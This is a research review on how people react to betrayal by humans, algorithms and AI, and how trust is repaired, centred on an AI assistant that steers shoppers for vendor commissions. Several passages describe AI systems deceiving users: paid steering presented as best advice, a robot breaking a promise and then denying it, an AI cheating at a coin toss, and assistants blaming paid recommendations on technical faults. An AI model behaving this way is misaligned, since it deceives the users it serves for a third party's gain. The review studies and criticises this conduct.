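Early experiments suggested that people react to a computer more as they would to dice than to another person. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues had 19 people play the ultimatum game in a brain scanner. The players believed that some offers to split $10 came from people they had just met and others from a computer. They rejected unfair offers more often when they thought a person had made them, and those offers also produced more activity in the anterior insula. The same region was later more active when people played trust games with a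 human than with a computer.

Players may have a practical reason to accept low offers from a computer, though. Rejecting a person's offer costs that person money, but a computer loses nothing, so a player who rejects its offer gives up money without punishing anyone. The players also hadn't relied on the computer for anything, and no company stood to profit from its low offers.

### Brandon and the algorithm

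In *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025), Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues tested how reluctant people are to rely on a machine, not how they punish it. They compared a human financial adviser with an algorithm that posed the same risk of betrayal. Kormylo's dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), contains an earlier version of the study and describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers recruited 275 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them join a video call. Each started with points worth $5 and played 40 rounds in a simulated market with one risky asset. The market was either good or bad, and had a 35% chance of switching after each round, so recent prices gave some clue to what would happen next. In every round, participants could decide how much to invest or let an adviser decide for them.

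Brandon, an MBA student who attended the sessions in professional dress, advised 131 of the participants. An algorithm, shown on screen as a graphic, advised the other 144. Both gave the same advice, because Brandon only submitted what the algorithm had calculated. In a trial, the algorithm's returns were 65% higher than those of volunteers who invested for themselves.

In the first ten rounds, participants used Brandon 55.6% of the time and the algorithm 56.9%. Some then read that the adviser occasionally made accidental errors. Others read that the adviser earned more by investing more often and would sometimes intentionally over-invest, even when not confident that the market was good. The rest got no warning.

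The table shows how often participants used each adviser over the remaining 30 rounds. The last two columns, calculated from Kormylo's regression, show how strongly they agreed afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they would feel betrayed if they lost money with the adviser's help.

| Warning | Used Brandon | Used the algorithm | Betrayal rating, Brandon | Betrayal rating, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
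| None | 45.1% | 40.6% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Self-interest | 29.1% | 46.2% | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The warning about self-interest reduced use of Brandon by 16 percentage points, but the warning about errors made no difference. Neither warning reduced use of the algorithm.

Kormylo had expected people to be averse to betrayal by algorithms too, though less than to betrayal by humans. Earlier research had found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know that computers have no feelings or intentions. Kormylo does see signs of a brief aversion to the algorithm in the first ten rounds after the warning, but the regression hardly supports this, since it implies that the warning reduced use of the algorithm by less than one percentage point in those rounds.

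A smaller experiment with 123 students at Virginia Tech gave similar results. It used a different human adviser and recruited through a laboratory that bans deception, so the students had more reason to believe the warnings. Use of the human adviser fell by 12 points, which narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Use of the algorithm rose by 8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

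A weighted average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 14 points for the human and a rise of about 7 for the algorithm. The margin of error for the algorithm is around 9 points, so the warning is unlikely to have reduced its use by more than about 2 points. This is fairly good evidence that participants had little or no aversion to betrayal by this particular algorithm.

*Till Tech Do Us Part* says in its abstract that refusing the human's advice reduced people's earnings by 20%, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. In the main experiment, participants with Brandon earned $10.29 on average without a warning and $2.15 less with the warning about self-interest, a difference that was not quite significant. But the group warned about self-interest used Brandon in only about five fewer rounds. The unwarned group made a profit of roughly 13 cents a round, so even if Brandon's returns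 were 65% higher than participants' own, five rounds without him should have cost well under a dollar. Participants warned about Brandon's errors also earned $1.50 less than the unwarned group, although they used him just as often.

Chance may explain much of this, but the students' earnings fell by a similar $2.13, and that result was highly significant. They refused advice in only two or three more of the 20 rounds that Kormylo analysed, so something else probably also lowered their earnings. The warning may have led them to invest more timidly when they decided for themselves.

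### What "betrayal" by the algorithm meant

The warnings never used the word "betrayal". Participants in the algorithm group read that investment algorithms like this one "are designed to earn revenue" based on how often they invest. But the warning did not include who received the revenue, and no company appeared in the experiment. In Brandon's case, participants could see who would benefit from the extra investing.

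In every round, participants saw a short reminder that the algorithm would sometimes invest too much when the state of the market was uncertain. The reminder left out both the revenue and the word "intentionally", which made the algorithm's motive even less obvious. A man who earns more when he invests looks greedy if he over-invests, but an algorithm that does the same could just be badly tuned. Some participants may have taken the reminder as a warning about the algorithm's quality.

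The betrayal question was also imprecise because it was about how people would feel after losing money, which can happen even with an honest adviser. Without a warning, participants were slightly more likely to say they would feel betrayed by a loss if the adviser was the algorithm rather than Brandon, though that difference could be due to chance. Two other questions, about being misled and having one's trust violated, were more closely related to the adviser's self-interest. The warning raised concern about Brandon by about two-thirds of a point on both questions and hardly affected concern about the algorithm.

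Brandon also had a face and a name, and participants had met him on the call. Kormylo suggests that this contact may have increased both their trust and their fear of betrayal. An AI assistant that chats with its users and remembers their preferences resembles Brandon more than a graphic does, so the result may not apply to it. According to a citation in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), Erlei and Rau also found much less betrayal aversion when they studied trust in a large language model, the kind of system behind today's assistants.

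### A machine that copies people

In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) had people play a trust game with either a human or a machine that made each choice as often as humans did. Participants trusted humans less than the machine, even though their beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to unknown odds were the same in both versions.

The researchers also used software to read trusters' facial expressions while they decided, and found more anger when the trustee was human. Nobody had cheated them yet, so if the expressions did show anger, it was probably about something they expected. This supports the idea that people avoid trusting partly to avoid a bad feeling. But expressions are an imperfect guide to emotion, because people also frown when they concentrate.

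Polipciuc's similar comparison found betrayal aversion in one experiment but not the other, so the result from *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* is further evidence but not conclusive.

Its machine is also a poor stand-in for an AI assistant, because it had no aims and only made selfish choices at random, as often as strangers do. People may well prefer a random device to a stranger who could cheat them, but a vendor can set up its assistant to earn the vendor money.

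### Less trust in an AI that plays for someone else

In other experiments, people trust AI less than humans. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) compared how about 2,900 participants treated other people and AI in five economic games. In the trust game, 73% trusted a human and 62% trusted an AI that made the decision for another participant. Trustees also gave back less when an AI had decided to trust them. Together, these effects reduced average earnings in the trust game by 3.5%.

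*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* attributes participants' lower trust in AI to their expectations. They rated the AI less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, at 2.08 compared with 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. When Delle Foglie and colleagues kept expectations equal, their participants preferred the machine. The two results are compatible, because a person who minds betrayal by a machine less may still trust it less if they expect it to behave worse.

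Petrova (2026) reports a similar pattern in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, possibly from the same research, and adds that people behave normally when unsure whether an AI is making the decisions. This suggests that they react only when they know an AI is involved.

Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, describe the two kinds of trust as economically similar but emotionally different. A vendor that only counted its assistant's users would miss such a difference.

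A more humanlike assistant would not necessarily bring back the fear of betrayal that participants felt towards Brandon. In one experiment, people learned that an AI trustee was trying to maximise its own points, then chose how many of their 100 points to send it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) reports that humanlike design made people see the AI as more human, but its effects on trust varied around the world. So a vendor can't assume that a friendlier voice will make users either more trusting or more wary.

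### A data leak that felt like betrayal

Erlei and colleagues found that people report feeling betrayed when an AI service leaks their data. In their experiment, 610 online participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 40 cents and a personalised one worth 70 cents, put together by an AI assistant. The assistant needed personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and cost the participant another 60 cents.

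Some participants gave the assistant their gender, age and income range, while others gave data about their preferences, such as their willingness to take risks. A neutral group also shared personal details but faced no leak, and a lottery decided who paid the extra 60 cents for using the assistant. The cost and the odds were the same as for a leak, so any difference between the groups should reflect something other than money.

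In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated how much a leak, or losing the lottery, made them feel that their trust had been violated, that they had been betrayed and that they had made a mistake. Erlei and colleagues averaged the three answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The neutral group scored about 2.8. Scores were 1.06 points higher for a leak of preference data and 0.90 higher for a leak of demographic data. Adjusting for participants' general concern about privacy and whether they had used the assistant narrowed these gaps only slightly, to 0.96 and 0.84.

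The increase of almost a point is slightly larger than the one Kormylo found for Brandon. But feeling that one has made a mistake is regret, which people can feel without being betrayed. Only 293 participants had used the assistant, and only some of them had their data leaked, so most participants were answering about a leak that had not happened to them. It is also unclear whether they felt betrayed by the assistant, the shopping platform or the seller that used their data to charge more.

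Feeling betrayed did not always change what people did. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, about half of each group used the assistant. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, 56% of the neutral group used it, compared with 42% of those who shared preference data and 34% of those who shared demographic data. Participants reported feeling about equally betrayed in both cases.

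Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague odds made people pessimistic. With a 30% chance of a leak, the assistant was worth 12 cents more on average than the standard basket, which may have been enough to outweigh a dislike of leaks. Someone who feared a 50% chance would expect to gain nothing from using the assistant, so even a slight dislike could put them off. On this account the dislike was real but small, at least when only cents were at stake.

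Participants could also bid for a label that would protect them from leaks in a second round. Those who learned their data had leaked raised their bids by an average of 6 or 7 cents, while losing the lottery had no such effect. The bids are better evidence than the questionnaire because they involved real money and followed an actual leak.

But participants did not retaliate. Before they knew whether their data had leaked, they stated the highest price they would pay the seller's algorithm for a product. The algorithm charged more if it had their data, and if the price was above their limit, neither side earned anything. The threat of a leak did not make people refuse high prices more often. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people do not punish pricing algorithms for using private data. But participants may have seen no reason to punish the algorithm because, as in the early ultimatum games,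 a refusal would not have cost a human seller any money.

A leak did not seem to put people off in the second round either. The odds of using the assistant in that round were six times as high among those who had experienced a leak. The researchers think this may reflect resignation, but a simpler explanation is that only people who had chosen the assistant in the first round could experience a leak, and people who choose it once are likely to choose it again.

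### What interviewees minded

Banks's interviewees were more relaxed about data. Fifteen had mixed feelings about an AI that used a person's whole chat history for profit, and ten of those weighed its better performance or its openness against the lack of consent. Five interviewees thought the user should have known, and one of them said "the AI is being AI".

The 28 interviewees were much less forgiving of another invented exchange, in which an AI offers someone without a subscription a coin toss. If the person wins, they get another answer, and if they lose, they donate to a charity for AI welfare. The AI wins three times in a row and coyly denies cheating. Twenty interviewees thought this was bad behaviour, compared with six for the use of data. They talked about trickery, manipulation and hidden information. Some blamed programmers who were after money, and others said that nobody should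 be silly enough to gamble with an AI.

Banks designed the coin toss to depict unfairness and the data exchange to depict betrayal, but the coin toss is more like paid steering, because in both the user loses money through something they can't check while the system appears fair. In the data exchange, by contrast, the AI gives the person the answer they asked for and then admits what else it does with their information. People may therefore object strongly to an assistant that takes commissions even if they never think of it as disloyal.

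### Whose intention people see

These studies disagree less than they seem to if people's reactions depend on whether they think the harm was intended, and by whom. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) draw on attribution theory, the theory that people explain behaviour by either someone's character or their circumstances. People judge harm more harshly when they think someone freely chose it. Because people often think AI has no intentions of its own, they may see it as less culpable than a human.

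This fits most of the evidence so far. The machine that copied human choices had no aims, and the financial algorithm earned revenue for nobody in particular. When data leaked, a seller used it to charge the participant more. The AI in the coin toss appeared to cheat to raise money for its own cause.

The smoke alarms and air bags that people rejected for fear of betrayal are harder to explain, because they have no intentions either. Kormylo suggests that people may fear betrayal by an object when their physical safety is at stake but not when only money is. Another possibility is that people thought of the companies and regulators behind the devices, whereas nobody was visible behind the financial algorithm.

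None of these experiments varied who gained from the machine's behaviour. Kormylo's experiment could be repeated with three different warnings, namely the original, one about a programming error, and one that a named company earns a fee whenever the algorithm over-invests. If use of the algorithm fell only when the company was named, people would be averse to betrayal by the company through its software. If use still did not fall, acting through a machine would seem to protect the company from this reaction.

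People may also need to know how a system works before they see anything wrong with it. Banks cites research in which people often failed to recognise questionable AI behaviour as a moral violation, but recognised it more readily after learning about the underlying algorithm. A laptop buyer who sees an odd recommendation may blame bad software, but learning that the assistant ranks shops by commission would reveal the vendor's intention.

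### Outrage and blame

People who are angry at an algorithm do not necessarily blame the company that uses it. Bigman and colleagues found in 2023 that people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a human did. They were less inclined to think the algorithm was prejudiced, and less likely to hold the company responsible when an algorithm had made the decisions.

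I expect the reduction in outrage to be smaller for paid steering, though Bigman and colleagues did not test this. A company can end up with a discriminatory hiring algorithm by accident, for example by training it on past decisions, but a commission requires an agreement between a vendor and a retailer. Once that agreement is public, it is hard for the vendor to blame the recommendation on software that has no motives.

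People who blame the company may still blame the AI. Banks cites a study in which people who thought an AI had intentionally caused harm blamed both the AI and its developer. Similarly, Carro and Lagnado found that people's blame of an AI hardly changed when its developer was also careless.

Researchers do not agree on whether people blame AI more or less than a human who does the same thing. Banks writes that people generally blame AI more, whereas Leib and colleagues write that people see humans as more blameworthy for mistakes and immoral decisions. Both support their claims by citing what appears to be the same 2022 paper by Wilson and colleagues. Leib and colleagues also mention studies in which people held humans and AI about equally responsible. The answer may depend on whether a study asks about blame, responsibility or wrongness, which people can judge separately.

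People who follow an AI's advice can be blamed as well. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, evaluators could spend their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice from a human, from an AI or not at all. They punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness and more if it had encouraged generosity. The source of the advice did not affect the punishment, but evaluators held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice.

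In that experiment, the person who received advice harmed someone else, whereas the laptop buyer loses their own money. Still, mock jurors also shifted blame to victims and users when they could not blame the AI.

### Losing confidence in a machine that makes mistakes

People can also abandon an assistant because they think it performs badly. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use algorithms, and often specifically for the loss of confidence after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe, in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe it as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally perform better. They list several causes, including a wish to stay in control, a negative moral or emotional reaction to being judged by a machine, and a belief that human experts know things algorithms don't.

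Kormylo's review of this research gives a reason why mistakes may reduce trust in algorithms more than trust in people. People tend to think that human error is random, but they see an algorithm's error as a sign that the whole system is flawed. Users may therefore be less forgiving when software misreads a model number than when a shop assistant does.

According to the same review, people avoid algorithms less when they can change the output and when they believe that an algorithm learns from experience. Neither remedy would reassure someone who knows that an assistant takes commissions, and a system that learns could become better at earning them.

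Algorithm aversion is not universal either. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) notes that people prefer algorithms to human judgment in some settings. They may reject useful systems or rely too heavily on poor ones. Irlenbusch also warns that using an AI does not prove that someone trusts it. The participants who kept delegating to Kormylo's algorithm after the warning might have distrusted it but still thought it would invest better than they would.

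Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons for avoiding algorithms. People may believe algorithms are less capable, or they may dislike choosing them regardless of capability. The belief can be reasonable. A shopper who stops using an assistant because commissions have made its advice worse is not showing algorithm aversion in Sunstein and Gaffe's sense.

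Researchers can distinguish a feeling of betrayal from a loss of confidence only by comparing reactions to self-interest and to error in the same system, as Kormylo did. Participants used Brandon in 45% of rounds after the warning about errors and 29% after the warning about self-interest. They used the algorithm in 49% and 46% of rounds, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these participants had only read about the algorithm's errors, while algorithm aversion usually follows seeing an algorithm make an error.

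## How trust is repaired, by people and by machines, 2004 to 2026

Kormylo's participants could stop using an adviser, but neither Brandon nor the algorithm tried to regain their trust. Research on trust repair examines what happens when the trusted party does try, usually by apologising, denying the accusation, explaining what went wrong or promising to do better.

### An accountant under suspicion

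Kim and colleagues had 200 students play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter raised an allegation that the candidate had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return in her previous job, either because she didn't know the tax code or on purpose. In some versions the candidate apologised, took responsibility and said it would not happen again. In others she denied it and blamed office politics. The recruiter had no evidence either way.

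In a second experiment, 444 students watched the interviews and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board, whose independent audit had found the job applicant either guilty or innocent. Students in both experiments rated her integrity and how likely they were to hire her, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Allegation and reply | Integrity: unproven | Integrity: guilty | Integrity: cleared | Hiring: unproven | Hiring: guilty | Hiring: cleared |
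|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Deliberate, apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Deliberate, denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

In a pilot study, other students rated the accountant's integrity at 5.11 before they heard that she had misfiled a tax return on purpose and 2.14 immediately afterwards. The rating recovered to only 2.73 when she apologized, but to 4.39 when she denied it. When she was accused of not knowing the tax code, an apology worked better than a denial. An apology admits the act but suggests that the person will change. People readily believe that an accountant can learn the tax code, so the prospect of change outweighs the admission. They doubt that a cheat will become honest, so when the misfiling was deliberate,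 the admission matters more.

The board's guilty ruling removed the advantage of denial. Students thought a guilty cheat about equally dishonest whether she had apologised or lied, but they were much less willing to hire the liar. Kim and colleagues warn that a false denial carried almost no penalty on most of their measures, so guilty people may be tempted to try it. The hiring ratings suggest that a cheat would do better to deny unless the chance of proof was above about 40%, though this figure is rough because it compares two different groups of students. A vendor that takes commissions leaves contracts and payment records, so denial may well be a worse choice for it than for an accountant who faces only hearsay.

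Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that silence is also a poor response to both kinds of allegation, because it does not address guilt or show that the person will change. The advice for companies conflicts. Fuoli and colleagues note that specialists in crisis communication have generally considered apology the best way to restore a company's image, whereas experiments on trust between people favour denial when someone is accused of abusing trust for personal gain.

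The students in the accountant experiments were judging a stranger on behalf of an imaginary firm. She had not cheated them, and they would never have to work with her.

### A partner who took everything twice

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied people who had dealt with an untrustworthy partner themselves. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, received $6 in each round of a trust game. They could keep it or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. Participants expected to play at least seven rounds with the same person and were paid for one round, drawn at random.

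The partner was in fact scripted to return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants learned the partner's choice even when they had kept their money.

The partner also lied to half of the participants. Before round 1, the partner sent them a handwritten note promising to return $12, and before round 2 sent another promising to really do so this time. Before round 3, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every round, an apology, both or neither.

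Average earnings imply that about 45% of participants who received no messages passed the money in the first two rounds, compared with 71% of those who received the false notes. Among participants who got neither a promise nor an apology, an average of about 57% passed in rounds 3 to 6 if the partner had not lied, and 36% if it had. Curves fitted to each group's choices estimated that, if the good behaviour continued, passing would level off at about 89% without lies and 52% with them.

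The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to or took from the share who passed.

| Message | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies before rounds 1 and 2 | +35 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, no earlier lies | – | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Promise, after lies | – | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
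| Apology, no earlier lies | – | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Apology, after lies | – | −1 | +2 | +5 | +5 | +6 |

In round 3, participants whose partner had just taken everything twice were equally wary whether or not it had lied to them. The lies made a difference only once the partner started behaving well, when they slowed the recovery of trust. As the $9 returns continued, most participants whose partner had only been greedy trusted it again, but many of those whose partner had also lied did not.

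Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. The gap in round 6 is well supported, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The evidence that the gap is permanent is weaker, because it comes from a curve fitted to a few rounds, and the margin of error on the long-run gap is about 33 points. The lies also persuaded more people to pass early on, so more of them lost money, which may have contributed to their later caution.

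If the partner had not lied before, a promise had a large effect at first, but a few rounds of good behaviour eventually had as much effect without one. After lies, people mostly ignored the promise. The apology hardly mattered in either case. It expressed regret but offered no compensation, explanation or commitment, whereas the accountant's apology had included a promise. In *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, Tomlinson (2012) also separated apologies from promises in a trust game, and found that the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it.

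Averaged over all the groups, a partner who lied would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who was greedy but silent. In the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the silent partner $6.48. The liar would have been ahead after four rounds but about $3 behind after six. A vendor that needs revenue this quarter may give more weight to the early gain than to the later loss.

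### Why honest conduct repairs so little

An honest act is weak evidence of good character, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them. Someone who cheats one time in five is honest the other four, so a single honest act is almost as likely to come from that person as from someone who never cheats. If a cheat always behaves well when watched, good conduct under observation is no evidence of character.

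The last round of the money game fits this account. Before round 7, the experimenters announced that it would be the final one. Significantly fewer participants passed money than in round 6, even though the partner had returned $9 four times in a row. A selfish partner would have a reason to share only while more rounds remained, and participants apparently suspected that theirs had been sharing for that reason.

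Lies matter so much because they rule out an innocent explanation. A partner who keeps $18 might be thoughtless or might not expect anyone to share. Schweitzer and colleagues argue that a note promising $12 shows that the partner took the money on purpose. An assistant is like the partner who sent the note if it calls a laptop the best choice for the buyer when it has found the same one for less.

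Good conduct improved the partner's ratings more when the partner had promised it. After the game, participants rated the partner's honesty, integrity and reliability, and their trust in it, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.48 when the partner had sent no messages and 4.77 when it had promised to return $9 and done so. When the partner had lied earlier, keeping the same promise raised the average only from 2.21 to 2.65.

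These participants could also notice good conduct more easily than most users could. They saw what the partner returned in every round, even when they had kept their money. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recovery. A user who cancels a subscription doesn't see the assistant's later recommendations, and one who stays can't easily tell whether they are honest.

People's opinions of robots may recover just as unevenly. In a study listed by CPS-VO, an online archive of research on computer-controlled machinery, people's opinion of a robot's performance recovered when it behaved well for a period after violating their trust, but their opinion of its process (how it works) and purpose (what it is meant to do) did not. If users think of a commission as part of an assistant's purpose, better recommendations alone might not restore their trust.

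### A robot that broke its promise

Few experiments test disloyalty by a machine. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players scored points by shooting asteroids and occasionally received a power-up, which could either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

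Before round 3, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, then broke that promise. With some participants, it cried out that it had hit the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like an error. With others, it celebrated, which made the broken promise look like disloyalty. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

Participants received a power-up of their own in the next round. 21% used it to freeze Echo after the supposed error, compared with 45% after the celebration and 60% after Echo celebrated and then denied everything. Freezing Echo earned participants fewer points than using the asteroid blaster, an average of 58 against 90. Many who froze Echo said they wanted to retaliate, although most participants, whatever they chose, also mentioned strategy.

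This is better evidence that people punish disloyal machines than the experiment on leaked data, where participants did not retaliate against the pricing algorithm. Echo had a name and a body, had made its promise aloud and was trying to win. A text-based assistant lacks some of these features, though it can make promises. The stakes were only points in a game, and the sample was small.

The anger also passed quickly. Participants received two more power-ups, and by then those who had seen the celebration were no more likely to freeze Echo than those who had seen an error. But participants who heard an apology for the celebrated attack still trusted Echo less at the end of the game, rating their trust at 2.88 out of 7, compared with 3.54 for those who heard an apology for the error. Similarly, in the surveys of online complainants, the desire for revenge faded while the desire to avoid the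 company grew.

Echo's denial provoked retaliation, whereas the accountant's denial had helped her. This is probably because participants had just watched Echo do what it denied. Similarly, the students who knew that the accountant was guilty reacted badly to her false denial, at least when deciding whether to hire her.

### Apologies for errors

Most of the other experiments with machines concern errors. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, a study of how explanations affect trust after a financial adviser's mistakes, gives a reason for this focus when it describes algorithmic errors as typically failures of competence. It recommends explaining what the system can and cannot do. This is sensible advice for the misread model number, but an assistant that earns commissions as its vendor intended has not failed in competence.

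Recent work still concentrates on how a machine should apologize for a mistake. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (2026) plans an online box-sorting task in which a robot makes an error and then gives either an ordinary or a funny apology. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people compared routine, empathetic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot. They generally preferred the explanatory one, but disagreed about which was best when the chatbot had made something up. The study measured which apology people preferred, which may not be the one that makes them rely on the chatbot again.

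*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked trust before and after errors by a construction robot. Trust started at 65.3, when participants had only read about the robot, and rose to 76.5 after it delivered materials and displayed a happy face, as one would expect if people take success as good evidence of skill. A scripted failure then lowered trust to about 57. The robot apologised with a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. After a failure in another task, the same approach recovered 38%. Trust ended at 61.0, only about four points below where it had started, despite the two failures.

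An explanation can help because it attributes the error to an innocent cause and shows that someone has dealt with it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that delivers to the wrong room can explain that a smudge on its cameras caused the mistake and that staff have cleaned the lens. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), which examines chatbots that correct their own false statements, cites earlier work in which the best way to repair trust after a competence violation was to show that one could find and fix the problem.

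An honest explanation of paid steering would be much less reassuring. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study by Bai and Chen of a robot that failed at a navigation task. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust the most, and blaming a lack of integrity repaired it the least. Fixing the problem by recommending the cheaper listing would not reassure the laptop buyer much either, because it would show that the assistant could have done so all along.

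Verbal repairs also lose their effect with repetition. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that kept making mistakes. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises their result as a "three strikes" limit, since none of these strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three violations. *When Robots Say No* points out that each new mistake may have come too soon for trust to recover from the last one. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise to do better than when it errs again after a simpler repair.

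The results for single errors are also inconsistent. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists possible reasons, including the timing of the repair, the severity and type of the violation, and how human the robot seems. Zhang (2021) sorted robots' technical failures into errors of logic, meaning and form, because machines can fail in ways that do not fit the categories psychologists use for people. In other experiments described in *WSM-Aware HRI*, logic errors often damaged trust most, and apologies in which the robot took the blame worked reasonably well for all kinds of failure. In some conditions, a denial was worse than saying nothing.

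### An apology that the vendor wrote

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. An assistant caught steering a buyer can express all six, but most of them depend on someone else. Only the vendor can pay a refund or end the arrangement with the retailer. The assistant also can't guarantee a promise never to take commissions again, because the vendor can change its instructions at any time.

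Regret is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the system has feelings. A person's regret reassures the victim partly because the same person decides whether to repeat the betrayal. Even an assistant that felt regret could not offer that reassurance, because the vendor makes the decision and the assistant's feelings need not affect it.

Apologies may influence users even if they don't predict future conduct. Echo's apology cut retaliation from 44% to 22%, averaged over the error and the celebration. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* describes research in which robots' apologies worked better when people thought the robot could feel emotion. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* argues that repairing trust means both restoring positive expectations and dealing with the negative emotions that follow a violation. An apology might soothe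 those emotions.

A vendor can design its assistant to seem capable of emotion, test different apologies on customers, and use the one that keeps the most subscribers. A vendor that still takes commissions can do this as easily as one that has stopped, so users cannot tell from an apology's wording which kind of vendor they are dealing with. An apology from the vendor itself is somewhat more informative, because it may admit facts that customers could use in court, but users must still judge whether the vendor's conduct has changed.

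Sebo and colleagues raise a concern about designing robots that misdescribe their own conduct. People forgive errors more readily than disloyalty, so a designer has a reason to make a robot present disloyalty as a mistake. For example, an assistant might blame a technical fault for a paid recommendation. If users found out, they could hold the lie against the vendor as well as the disloyalty.

### Refunds, incentives and audits

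Compensation is harder to fake than regret. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan in which players who had failed to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma apologised or offered to do penance, and both helped to restore cooperation. Sebo and colleagues report that in later work by the same group with Daniels, apologies had more effect when they came with larger amends. The violations in these games were deliberate, so they are closer to an assistant steering users for pay than a robot's wrong turn is, but both sides were human.

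If Bohnet is right about damages, a $200 refund would return the laptop buyer's money without making up for the betrayal. It could still discourage the vendor from steering users. If the vendor earned a $20 commission on each laptop and had to refund $200 for each case of steering that users or auditors detected, steering would stop being profitable once they detected more than one case in ten. To pay the refunds, the vendor would also have to identify which recommendations it had steered, which an apology does not require.

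The vendor could instead stop taking commissions. No experiment described here tests this as a repair, but Malhotra and Murnighan found in 2002 that binding contracts could hinder the growth of trust, because people credited good behaviour to the contract and not to the other person. Users of an assistant that can no longer earn commissions might likewise rely on its advice without thinking any better of the vendor. That would probably satisfy a shopper who only wants a good laptop, but users might leave as soon as the vendor proposes a new source of income.

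Users cannot observe good conduct for themselves, and outside checks address this problem. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* lists contracts and third-party certification among the safeguards that reduce perceived risk. The best experimental evidence is the accountancy board's audit. The candidate who denied deliberate misfiling and was then cleared scored 5.30 for integrity and 5.67 for hiring, compared with 5.11 and 4.84 in the pilot study, before any allegation. The groups were different, but the comparison suggests that the audit removed the suspicion completely. It did much less for a candidate who had apologised for deliberate misfiling before the board cleared her of it, and her integrity score was only 3.39.

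This is encouraging for an honest vendor under suspicion. It should deny the accusation and let an independent auditor examine its records, but users also have to understand the audit. After Madoff's fraud, clients seem to have cared little whether someone other than their adviser held their assets.

The audit is weaker evidence about a vendor that did take commissions, because it cleared the candidate by finding that nothing had happened. The guilty-verdict version offers only a hint about what might help after real misconduct. Students who learned that the candidate had cheated and apologised rated her integrity at 2.63, but their willingness to hire her was 4.07, slightly above the middle of the scale. The board had let her keep her licence and said it would reconsider if she broke the rules again. Perhaps the students were willing to hire someone they thought dishonest as long as a regulator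 was watching her. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and left dismissals, new rules and oversight committees to future research.

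## AI assistants with paying advertisers, 2024 to 2026

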